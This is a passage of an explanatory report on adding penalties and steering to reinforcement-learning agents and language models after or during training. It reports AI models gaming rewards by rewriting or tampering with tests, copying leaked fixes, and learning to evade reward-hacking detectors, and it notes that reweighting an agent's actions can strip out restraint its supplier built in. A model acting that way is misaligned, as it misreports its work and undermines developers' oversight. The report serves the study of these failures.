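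At α = 0.5 the robot still crosses the bed on 44% of its trips, because the mixture keeps half of the robot's original probability. At α = 1 it almost never crosses, but it stays at home half the time. The classifier rates taking the gravel and staying at home as equally harmless, and has no information about which one delivers the parcel.

Subtracting a fixed amount from a Q-value, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, avoids this problem. If the company subtracts 10 from the Q-value of crossing, the robot takes the gravel on 99.7% of its trips, because it still uses its own Q-values to choose between the gravel and staying at home.

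### The MACHIAVELLI games

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the mixture on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. In each scene the player picks from a list of actions, and labels record whether an action involves killing, deception, stealing or other wrongdoing. The points score is the percentage of a game's available points that the player earns. The violation score is the player's violations as a percentage of those committed by a player who picks at random, so a score of 162 means 62% more violations than random play.

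They chose ten games in which many kinds of violation occur, and trained a separate agent on each to collect points only. They then combined the agents with the classifiers without further training. The table also includes an agent with an "artificial conscience", which Pan and colleagues designed to restrain the agent during training, and one that ignored points and used the benchmark's correct labels to avoid violations.

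| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points alone | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Same agent, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
| Same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Same agent, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Correct labels only | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

Even with a small weight on the classifier (α = 0.2), the agent lost about a third of its points and well over half of its lead over random play. Drawing from this mixture is like letting the classifier make one choice in five. In a game of 20 choices, the agent would make all of them itself only about 1% of the time, and one odd choice can spoil a multi-step plan.

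At α = 1, neither the agent using the classifiers nor the agent with correct labels took points into account when choosing actions. The first earned no more points than random play and the second did hardly any better, so the classifiers' mistakes can't be the main reason for the low score.

The classifiers caught about 90% of violations on average, but they also raised many false alarms. Judging by the figures, only about one in nine actions flagged for killing actually involved it, and only about one in 75 for unfair treatment. Mujtaba and colleagues accepted this because they considered a missed violation worse than a false alarm.

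Steering an agent away from one kind of violation also affected the others. Killing, physical harm and power-seeking tended to fall together, while deception and spying tended to rise as they fell. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that this is because lying is often the alternative to killing in the games. A company that steers an agent away from one violation therefore has to check what the agent does instead.

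### A conscience built in during training

While the conscience agent trained, a language model scored each action for immorality, harm to other characters' wellbeing and power-seeking. The program then lowered the Q-values of high-scoring actions, the same kind of policy shaping that Hendrycks and colleagues had used. The conscience agent kept 93% of the plain agent's points and removed about 91% of the plain agent's violations above the level of random play.

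Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that test-time shaping does better than training an agent with policy shaping (the conscience agent). At α = 0.5, the test-time agent did have fewer total violations, 100 compared with 106, but it also earned far fewer points, 15.6 compared with 27.65. At α = 0.2, the two had practically the same number of violations and the conscience agent earned 8 more points, so a developer who can train the agent would do better with the conscience at that level of violations. Mujtaba and colleagues tried only one setting of the conscience, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stricter one could match the lower violation scores and still keep more points.

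The advantage of test-time shaping looks larger for single kinds of violation, but each test-time score there comes from an agent steered away from only that kind, whereas the conscience agent had to avoid all of them at once. For planning or wishing to harm others, for example, the score was 75 with test-time shaping at α = 0.5 and 114 for the conscience agent.

Neither agent learned from a penalised reward, so we can't tell from the study whether a reward penalty would have done better or worse than test-time shaping.

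For a company that can't retrain its finished agent, the relevant comparison is with the plain agent's 162. Mixing cut that to 106 but also reduced the points by a third.

### Undoing earlier training

If the classifier's scores keep their original signs, the same formula makes actions that look like violations more likely. Mujtaba and colleagues tried this on the conscience agents. At α = 0.8, killing rose from 102 to 163, about the level of the agent trained for points alone. Deception rose from 98 to 162, above that agent's 142. The steered agents also played much worse, scoring 14.6 points.

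Mujtaba and colleagues present reweighting a finished agent's actions as a way to correct an agent trained with the wrong values. But anyone who can do this can also remove restraint that the supplier put there on purpose.

Steering the conscience agent towards even fewer violations, with α = 0.2, reduced the total only from 105.7 to 104.0, while points fell from 27.65 to 18.3.

### Multiplying the probabilities

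A mixture sends the robot home because it adds the classifier's probabilities to the robot's own. If the company multiplies them instead and rescales the results to sum to 1, an action needs a reasonable probability from both the robot and the classifier to be likely. The robot then takes the gravel on 98% of its trips, crosses the bed on about 2% and stays at home on 0.2%.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula of this kind:

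π′(a) is proportional to P_RL(a) × exp(λ × score(a))

Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The aim was fairness, meaning that an agent trained to maximise the total reward of several groups should share it more evenly, without retraining. The score comes from a second network, which estimates how an action will affect fairness over the rest of the episode. This network needs as input what each group has received so far, because an action that helps the worst-off group in one episode may help the best-off group in another.

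The results varied widely. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the steered agents kept the two populations more even than agents trained for fairness from the start. In a game with four crops, an agent trained with PPO collected almost only one crop. Steering raised its total reward from 700 to 804 but raised the amount of its least-collected crop only from 0.01 to 0.03. PPO trained for fairness collected 52 of that crop, with a total reward of 483. With another algorithm, A2C, training for fairness didn't increase the amount of the least-collected crop.

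One likely reason for the weak result with PPO is that the second network scores each action as if the agent will then return to roughly its old behaviour. It therefore gives almost no value to a step towards a distant crop, because the agent would turn back under its old policy. A company that wants to change an agent's whole route, rather than a single choice, could have the same problem with a classifier that judges one step at a time.

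This method also requires training. Siddique and colleagues don't change the original agent, but they train the second network on records of that agent acting with some random moves mixed in, so the company needs a place where the agent can safely make those moves.

### A comparison with reward shaping

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues later compared test-time shaping with a change to the reward. Their agent defends a simulated computer network by removing malware, setting up decoys and restoring machines. The task reward is never above zero. It falls when the attacker controls machines or disrupts a service, and when the agent restores a machine, because this interrupts the users' work.

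The researchers left certain critical servers, such as those that hold the database or check passwords, out of this reward. They then tried to make the agent protect these servers for confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three standard goals of information security. The alignment score is the share of steps on which the agent took an action that served the chosen goal. An agent trained on the task reward alone scored 0.

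Test-time shaping mixed this agent's probabilities with those of a policy that rates each action by how much it protects the critical servers. Reward shaping trained new agents with a bonus of λ for each action that improved the chosen goal. The table shows the results for confidentiality. Episodes were longer on the larger networks, which explains part of the fall in reward.

| Machines | Task reward alone: reward | Bonus, λ = 3: alignment | Bonus: reward | Test-time, α = 1: alignment | Test-time: reward |
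|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −588 | 0.90 | −723 | 1.00 | −3,648 |
| 31 | −1,054 | 0.72 | −1,538 | 1.00 | −7,150 |
| 46 | −2,102 | 0.55 | −3,136 | 1.00 | −11,987 |
| 61 | −2,358 | 0.06 | −4,028 | 1.00 | −16,992 |

On the smallest network, reward shaping did much better overall than test-time shaping. Its alignment averaged 0.91 over the three goals, and it gave up far less task reward. The test-time agent at α = 1 earned less than a defender that only watched the network (−3,199). With 61 machines, however, reward shaping's alignment averaged only 0.09, while test-time shaping stayed at 1.00.

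A score of 1.00 at α = 1 is less impressive than it looks, because the score counts how often the agent picks actions that serve the goal, and a policy built to pick those actions makes every choice. At α = 0.5 the score is about 0.5 for the same reason.

Damage to the critical servers is a better test, and its results are more mixed. Mujtaba and colleagues report a weighted measure of damage across all three goals. With 16 machines and availability as the goal, the damage was 0.61 for the original agent, 0.09 with test-time shaping and 0.01 with the bonus, so the bonus protected the servers better despite its lower alignment score. With 61 machines, the bonus no longer reduced the damage, while test-time shaping kept it at 0.08. But when the goal was confidentiality, the bonus reduced the damage on the largest network from 0.61 to 0.35, close to the 0.31 achieved by test-time shaping, even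 though the bonus's alignment score was only 0.06.

Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that on larger networks the bonus becomes too rare or too diluted for the agent to learn from it. The number of possible actions rises from 178 to 673, so an untrained agent comes across the useful ones less often. They didn't test this explanation. The weight, λ, may also have been too small. Raising it from 1.5 to 3 increased the alignment for confidentiality from 0.31 to 0.72 on 31 machines and from 0.05 to 0.55 on 46. They didn't try values above 3.

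The study also used a bonus rather than a penalty. A bonus for repairing a server could encourage an agent to let the attacker back in and repair the server again, much as the bicycle agent earned its bonus by riding in circles. The very low damage on the small network suggests that this didn't happen there. A penalty for every step on which a critical server is compromised would remove this incentive, but nobody has compared such a penalty with test-time shaping on this task.

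### Switching only when something goes wrong

With a fixed α, the agent gives up task reward even when nobody is attacking the critical servers. The adaptive version sets α to 1 when the agent's observations show that an attacker has hit one of these servers. Otherwise it sets α to 0, which leaves the original policy in control of the defence.

This helped most when the attacker attacked other machines. In that case, with 16 machines and confidentiality as the goal, the adaptive agent's reward was −731, almost the same as the original agent's −729. With a fixed α, the reward was −804 at α = 0.5 and −2,964 at α = 1.

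When the attacker did target the critical servers, the benefit depended on the goal. For availability, the adaptive agent held the damage to 0.08, about the same as α = 1, and its reward was −1,842 instead of −5,492. For confidentiality, it performed about the same as a fixed α of 0.5, with a reward of −970 compared with −991.

The agent always switches policies late, because it detects an attack only after it has happened. If the attacker takes over a server at one step, the agent detects this at the next, and the server is unprotected in between. That may be acceptable for a computer that the agent can restore, but a robot that switches to a careful policy after stepping on flowers cannot undo the damage. Mujtaba and colleagues propose switching at early signs of an attack instead, which would need a detector that recognises those signs.

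### Choosing among the agent's own proposals

Some agents were trained without a reward to which a penalty could be added. Many robot arms, for example, now use diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and produce a short sequence of movements by refining random noise. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) deals with constraints that arise after such a policy is in use, such as a new shelf mounted above the robot's workspace.

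The policy produces different movements from different noise, so the program samples eight proposals at each decision and predicts where each would take the arm. It discards any that would bring the arm too close to an obstacle, then executes the remaining proposal that a separate value network rates highest for the task. If none remain, it uses a safety filter, which changes a proposal just enough to satisfy the constraint.

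The table gives the share of 200 episodes in which a simulated arm completed a task with a can and kept to the constraint throughout.

| New constraint | Policy alone | Safety filter | First safe proposal | Highest-rated safe proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | 34% | 61% | 60% | 89% |
| Fast obstacle | 28% | 49% | 53% | 85% |
| Limit on effort | 0% | 37% | 39% | 70% |
| Ceiling and wall | 8% | 47% | 47% | 79% |
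| Pillar | 17% | 53% | 49% | 86% |

In the worst of the five tests, the policy alone broke the constraint in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 2.5% with the filter and 0.5% with the full method. Taking the first safe proposal worked about as well as the filter, so most of the improvement in task success came from the value network. Moroncelli and Roveda trained this network on recordings of the finished policy, before they knew the constraints.

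The method depends on the policy proposing something safe. If a fraction β of its proposals are safe, the chance of finding at least one among N is

1 − (1 − β)^N

If each movement the policy proposes is independently safe with probability β, the chance that at least one of eight proposals is safe is 94% when β is 0.3 and 34% when β is 0.05. If the policy never proposes a safe movement, drawing more proposals doesn't help.

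A safe movement can also leave the robot in a place where the policy proposes nothing safe. For instance, a robot whose policy has only learned to go straight on may stop just short of an obstacle. Moroncelli and Roveda therefore estimate how likely the policy is to keep producing safe proposals over the next few decisions, to avoid movements that lead to such dead ends. In a test with a simulated vehicle whose usual route was blocked, this raised the success rate from 81% to 99%.

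An approved movement provably keeps to the constraint, however bad the value network is, provided that the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle are accurate to within a set margin. The company has to supply those predictions, and it is hard to see what they would look like for constraints such as "don't deceive anyone".

### Changing the surroundings

The garden's owner might do better to leave the robot unchanged and build a small footbridge over the flower bed. The robot would still go straight across, for a return of 8, without damaging the flowers.

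*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) studies this approach for side effects that the designers didn't foresee. The agent pursues its assigned task, and a person makes small changes to its surroundings that reduce the harm but still let the agent complete the task. In one example, a robot pushing a box across a room dirties a rug because its model of the task doesn't include the rug. The owner could cover or move the rug.

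In simulations of box-pushing and driving, such changes reduced the side effects without stopping the agent from completing its task. Most people surveyed by Saisubramanian and Zilberstein were willing to make minor changes of this kind. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) compare this approach with other ways of reducing side effects and find that the trade-offs depend on the setting.

Two of their conditions matter here. First, the side effects must be undesirable but not dangerous, since the agent may keep causing them until somebody notices and intervenes. Second, the agent must work out a new policy after each change, unless the change is "policy-preserving", meaning the old policy still suits the new surroundings.

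A finished agent usually can't work out a new policy, so the only options left are policy-preserving changes, such as the footbridge. A fence round the bed would require a new policy. A robot that could plan again would go round on the gravel, but one with a fixed policy might keep walking into the fence because it never met one in training.

### The access that each option needs

None of these options requires access to the reward the agent originally trained on. They differ in how much of the agent the company needs access to.

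| Option | Access to the agent | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing or multiplying probabilities | The probability or Q-value of every available action, and control over which one the agent takes | A classifier or value network that scores actions in advance |
| Adaptive mixing | The same | A sensor that reveals a violation while the agent is running |
| Choosing among proposals | Several proposals for each decision | Predictions of where each proposal leads, and a value network |
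| Blocking or replacing actions | The chosen action, before the agent carries it out | A check for each action, and a safe replacement |
| Changing the surroundings | None, if the old policy still works | Control of the place where the agent operates |

A supplier that offers its agent only over the internet may return a single action and no probabilities. If the agent picks its actions at random according to those probabilities, the company can send the same situation many times and count the answers. In 100 answers, the robot would choose the gravel about 12 times, enough to show that it sometimes makes that choice. But developers often set a finished agent to take its most likely action every time, in which case all 100 answers would be the same. The company can still block that action if it has a safe replacement, or change the surroundings. Otherwise it has to go back to the supplier.

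## How do penalties work when language models are trained?

A developer that trains its own language model by reinforcement learning usually writes the code that computes the reward, so it can subtract a penalty for a violation without anyone else's permission. Detecting the violation is harder. Many developers also use a training algorithm that rescales rewards, which changes the effect of a penalty of a given size.

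### Where the reward comes from

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, the prompt is the starting state and each token is an action. The reward usually comes once, for the whole answer. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe three sources for it:

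- a program that verifies the answer, for example by running tests on code
- a grading model, which is another language model that scores the answer against written criteria
- a preference model, which learns to score answers from pairs in which people chose the better one.

A preference model's scores have a definite scale. If answer A scores x points more than answer B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

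1 / (1 + exp(−x))

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, people would be expected to prefer it 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. These figures help a developer choose the penalty weight λ. A penalty of 0.5 cancels the lead of an answer that people would prefer 62% of the time, but it is too small to offset a habit that leads people to prefer an answer 88% of the time.

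The cost signal can come from the same kinds of source as the reward. A program can check whether an answer is over a length limit, but penalising harmful advice requires people, or a model trained on their judgements, to recognise it.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained two such models in *Safe RLHF* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately because the two often conflict. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

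Dai and colleagues used the helpfulness judgements to train a reward model and the harmlessness judgements to train a cost model. Comparisons between answers determine only differences in score, not the score at which an answer counts as harmful. They therefore also trained the cost model on labels of "harmful" and "harmless", which put the boundary between the two at a cost of zero. They could then set a limit on the average cost and let the Lagrangian method adjust λ.

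They compared the adjusted λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted λ, according to GPT-4's judgements of the answers. This search was much finer than the one in the RCPO robot experiments, so its result is stronger evidence for adjusting λ.

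Large fixed weights cause a particular problem here because harmless answers have negative costs. With a weight of 10, an answer with a cost of −2 gains 20 points, however useless it is. The model can therefore continue to increase its reward by becoming more cautious, even after its answers are safe enough.

Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. From the second round on, the researchers also found prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average cost with a guarantee that holds with high confidence.

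### What GRPO does to a penalty

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the program gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO doesn't need a critic to estimate values, so it takes less compute to run.

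Suppose a model writes four answers. Two are correct and earn a task reward of 1. One correct answer and one wrong answer each break a rule. The table shows what happens if the developer subtracts λ for each violation before GRPO rescales the rewards.

| Answer | Reward at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 10 | Advantage at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no violation | 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.095 |
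| Correct, violation | 0 | 0 | −9 | −0.896 |
| Wrong, no violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.896 |
| Wrong, violation | −1 | −1.414 | −10 | −1.095 |

The clean correct answer leads the clean wrong one by 1.41 at λ = 1 but by only 0.20 at λ = 10. At the higher value, training therefore encourages the wrong answer almost as strongly as the correct one.

For this group, being correct gives an answer a lead of 2/√(1 + λ²), and being clean gives it a lead of 2λ/√(1 + λ²), which can never exceed 2. Raising λ from 10 to 100 therefore increases the lead for being clean only from 1.99 to 2.00, but cuts the lead for being correct from 0.20 to 0.02.

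This happens only in groups where some answers violate the rule and others don't. If none of the four answers violated the rule, the correct ones would lead the incorrect ones by 2 for any λ. A large λ therefore weakens the task signal most while violations are still common.

The rescaling can also make a tiny penalty as strong as a large one. If all four answers are correct and two break the rule, a penalty of 0.01 gives rewards of 1, 1, 0.99 and 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1, the same as with a penalty of 10.

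If every answer in a group breaks the rule, the penalty has no effect, because it lowers every reward and the group mean by the same amount. When a model breaks a rule in 96% of its answers, about half of all groups of 16 contain only violations. The penalty therefore works better if the developer introduces it before violations become common.

### Rescaling reward and cost separately

A developer can avoid some of these effects by rescaling the task reward and the cost separately and combining them afterwards:

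advantage = rescaled reward − λ × rescaled cost

In the four-answer example, being correct now gives an answer a lead of 2 at any λ, so raising λ no longer shrinks the task signal. Being clean gives a lead of 2λ, so a badly chosen λ is still a problem. At λ = 10, the penalty counts ten times as much as the task. In the group where all four answers are correct, the clean answers now lead by only 0.02 at λ = 0.01.

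Separate rescaling also penalises rare violations more heavily. An answer that breaks the rule loses λ if half the answers in its group break it, but 3.9λ if only 1 in 16 does. This could help with violations that are otherwise hard to deter, but if a false alarm flags 1 answer in 16, that answer also loses 3.9λ.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) compared joint and separate rescaling, first in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. With joint rescaling, even a penalty weight of 0.01 cut visits to the lava to nearly the minimum. With separate rescaling, visits fell more gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

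They then trained a model that plans a car's path from images and text. The score for each scene ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives the wrong way or runs a red light. For the constrained versions, they targeted 99% compliance with the first three rules and adjusted the weights during training. The table gives average scores. "Fixed" refers to weights chosen by hand to suit the starting model's weaknesses.

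| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed weights, joint rescaling | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Fixed weights, separate rescaling | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Adjusted weights, joint rescaling | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Adjusted weights, separate rescaling | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Separate rescaling helped with both fixed and adjusted weights, but adjusting the weights generally helped more. With fixed weights, the car drove worse after reinforcement learning than before it. The best GRPO version stayed within the drivable area in only 92.8% of the real scenes, well short of the target. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a critic instead of groups, did best on the synthetic scenes.

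*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to robot arms controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. The arm has to move objects without touching an obstacle. To avoid real collisions, training takes place inside a second model that generates video showing the result of each movement. One network estimates from this video whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of contact. The program rescales the two signals separately and adjusts the penalty weight to keep the predicted risk of contact below a limit.

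The table shows how often the arm completed its task without a collision. SafeVLA is an earlier form of constrained training, and WMPO trains on generated video without a safety constraint.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | WMPO | SafeVLA | SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, obstacles placed as in training | 39.00% | 44.88% | 45.00% | 53.25% |
| Simulation, obstacles in new places | 43.38% | 46.12% | 49.50% | 49.62% |
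| Real robots | 10% | 18% | 36% | 70% |

The advantage almost disappeared when the obstacles moved. It was largest on the real robots, though each of the five tasks had only 10 trials. The experiments didn't include joint rescaling, so they don't show how much the separate rescaling contributed. When the researchers kept the penalty weight fixed at its starting value on one simulated task, the arm completed the task more often (68% of attempts compared with 60%) but completed it safely slightly less often (46% compared with 48%).

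The starting weight mattered much more than whether it was adjusted. On the same task, the rate of safe success was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor starting weight.

### When a wrong answer can earn as much as a right one

Rescaling doesn't help if the reward ranks the answers badly. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for staying within the limit. Under GRPO, the second reward is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for going over the limit, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect training.

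A short wrong answer therefore received the same reward as a long correct one. The models quickly learned to be brief, and their accuracy dropped early in training. Reducing the weight on length to 0.5 barely changed how often they went over the limit.

Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. A short correct answer now received a reward of 2, a long correct one 1, and a wrong one 0. The table shows the results for one model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

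| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Both rewards, joint rescaling | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Both rewards, separate rescaling | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward only if correct, joint rescaling | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length reward only if correct, separate rescaling | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditional reward and separate rescaling, the model was more accurate than before training and went over the limit far less often. This design suits a preference such as brevity, which matters only if the answer is right. It would be a poor way to penalise harmful advice, because a wrong answer would receive no penalty for also being harmful.

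Some developers instead leave out the division by the standard deviation. In the four-answer example, the lead for being correct then stays at 1, whatever λ is. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a task in which a model calls software tools, the model learned to make better calls but never learned the required format. With ordinary GRPO, it got the format right 76% of the time.

### Penalising reward hacking

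Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. Language models that write code have many opportunities to do this. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes a common kind of training environment, built from a past version of a public software project. The model has to fix a known bug, and the reward depends on whether its code passes hidden tests. If the environment's maker forgets to delete the project's later history, the model can find the real fix there and copy it.

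Models can also tamper with the tests. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic documented this in production training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for studying it, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submits one file with the problem and its solution, and another with the test that checks them. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, by changing the problem to an easier one, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

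Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly in this environment learned to cheat. They then trained the other models to imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating. After this, several more learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated on 96% of problems.

Tampering is easy to penalise, because a program can compare the submitted files with the originals. But Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned in this environment carried over to other programming tasks, such as those in the HumanEval benchmark. There, cheating meant writing code that worked only for the visible tests. Comparing files doesn't reveal this, so the researchers used another language model to detect it.

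Other forms of reward hacking are harder to define in advance. Baldo and colleagues trained one model to reply as a counsellor and another to write stories, using rewards from preference models. Without penalties, the share of the counsellor's replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

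To find such habits, a language model reads 32 answers every five training steps and looks for patterns that the preference model seems to reward. It can then add one penalty to a list. A smaller language model checks every answer against the list, and each match lowers the answer's reward by 0.5 points. The program drops a penalty from the list when it no longer finds the habit in a sample of answers.

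| Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling: best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling: benchmark score late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counselling: preference model's score late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Stories: best benchmark score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories: benchmark score late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Stories: preference model's score late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

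The preference models gave higher scores to the models trained without penalties, although those models' answers scored lower on separate benchmarks. The penalties corrected much of this error, but only for habits on the list. Replies beginning with "Okay" kept increasing at the same rate as before until a penalty explicitly covered them. Rare habits disappeared within a few training steps, while the most common ones continued at a low rate to the end. The counsellor's replies still contained between one and two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties.

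All these penalties depend on a detector. Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt fails and earns 0. If the detector catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 1/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 1.2, for cheating to earn less on average than an honest attempt. If it catches only half of cheating and wrongly flags 20% of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed about 3.3.

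*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models recognise reward hacking. The four best were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on records of models using tools over many steps than on other material. This weakness is serious because developers increasingly train models to do this kind of work.

A penalty that depends on a detector also rewards the model for avoiding detection. Later in training in *hacktrace* (2026), 46% of the solutions that passed the tests were cheating when the penalty relied on a simple text classifier, compared with 1.5% with a better detector.

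Developers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes how the model's developers removed leaked solutions from their coding environments and restricted network access. They then had a separate agent search for remaining exploits, and repeated the process until the agent found none in any environment. They also added examples to the model's earlier training to discourage cheating, and audited its behaviour during reinforcement learning. A cleaned environment needs no penalty weight, but it protects only against exploits that someone has thought to look for.

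### Who can change the reward

A developer that trains its own model can change the reward, the detector, the rescaling and the penalty weight. Other companies and users have less access.

| Who | What they can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Everything above | Nothing, apart from what its detectors miss |
| Maker of a training environment that the developer buys | The task, the tests and the score the environment returns | How the developer combines and rescales the score |
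| Customer who supplies a grader to a fine-tuning service | The score for each answer | The training algorithm, unless the service offers settings for it |
| User who only sends prompts | Neither the reward nor the model | All of the above |

The maker of an environment can subtract a penalty from the score before the environment returns it. But if the environment returns only the total, the developer can't rescale the reward and the cost separately, or adjust the penalty weight λ during training. It is more useful to return both numbers, as Safety Gym does. The maker is also in the best position to remove leaked solutions and record whether the model changed any tests.

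In a fine-tuning service that accepts a grader, the customer's program scores the answers and the service updates the model. The customer can subtract the penalty λc inside the grader without seeing the model's parameters, as long as the grader receives enough information to detect the violation. A grader that receives only the final answer, for example, can't penalise the model for deleting a file along the way. The penalised score must also fall within the range the service accepts. If that range is 0 to 1 and wrong answers already get 0, a correct answer with a violation can't score below them. To leave room for the penalty, the customer would have to give wrong answers without violations a higher score, such as 0.5.

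A user who only sends prompts can ask the model to avoid something, or discard answers that break a rule, but neither changes the reward or the model's parameters. Someone who runs a finished model on their own computers can also control how it generates text, which a user of an ordinary chat service can't. The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* requires this control because it applies the trade-off between reward and cost during token selection, leaving the model's parameters unchanged.
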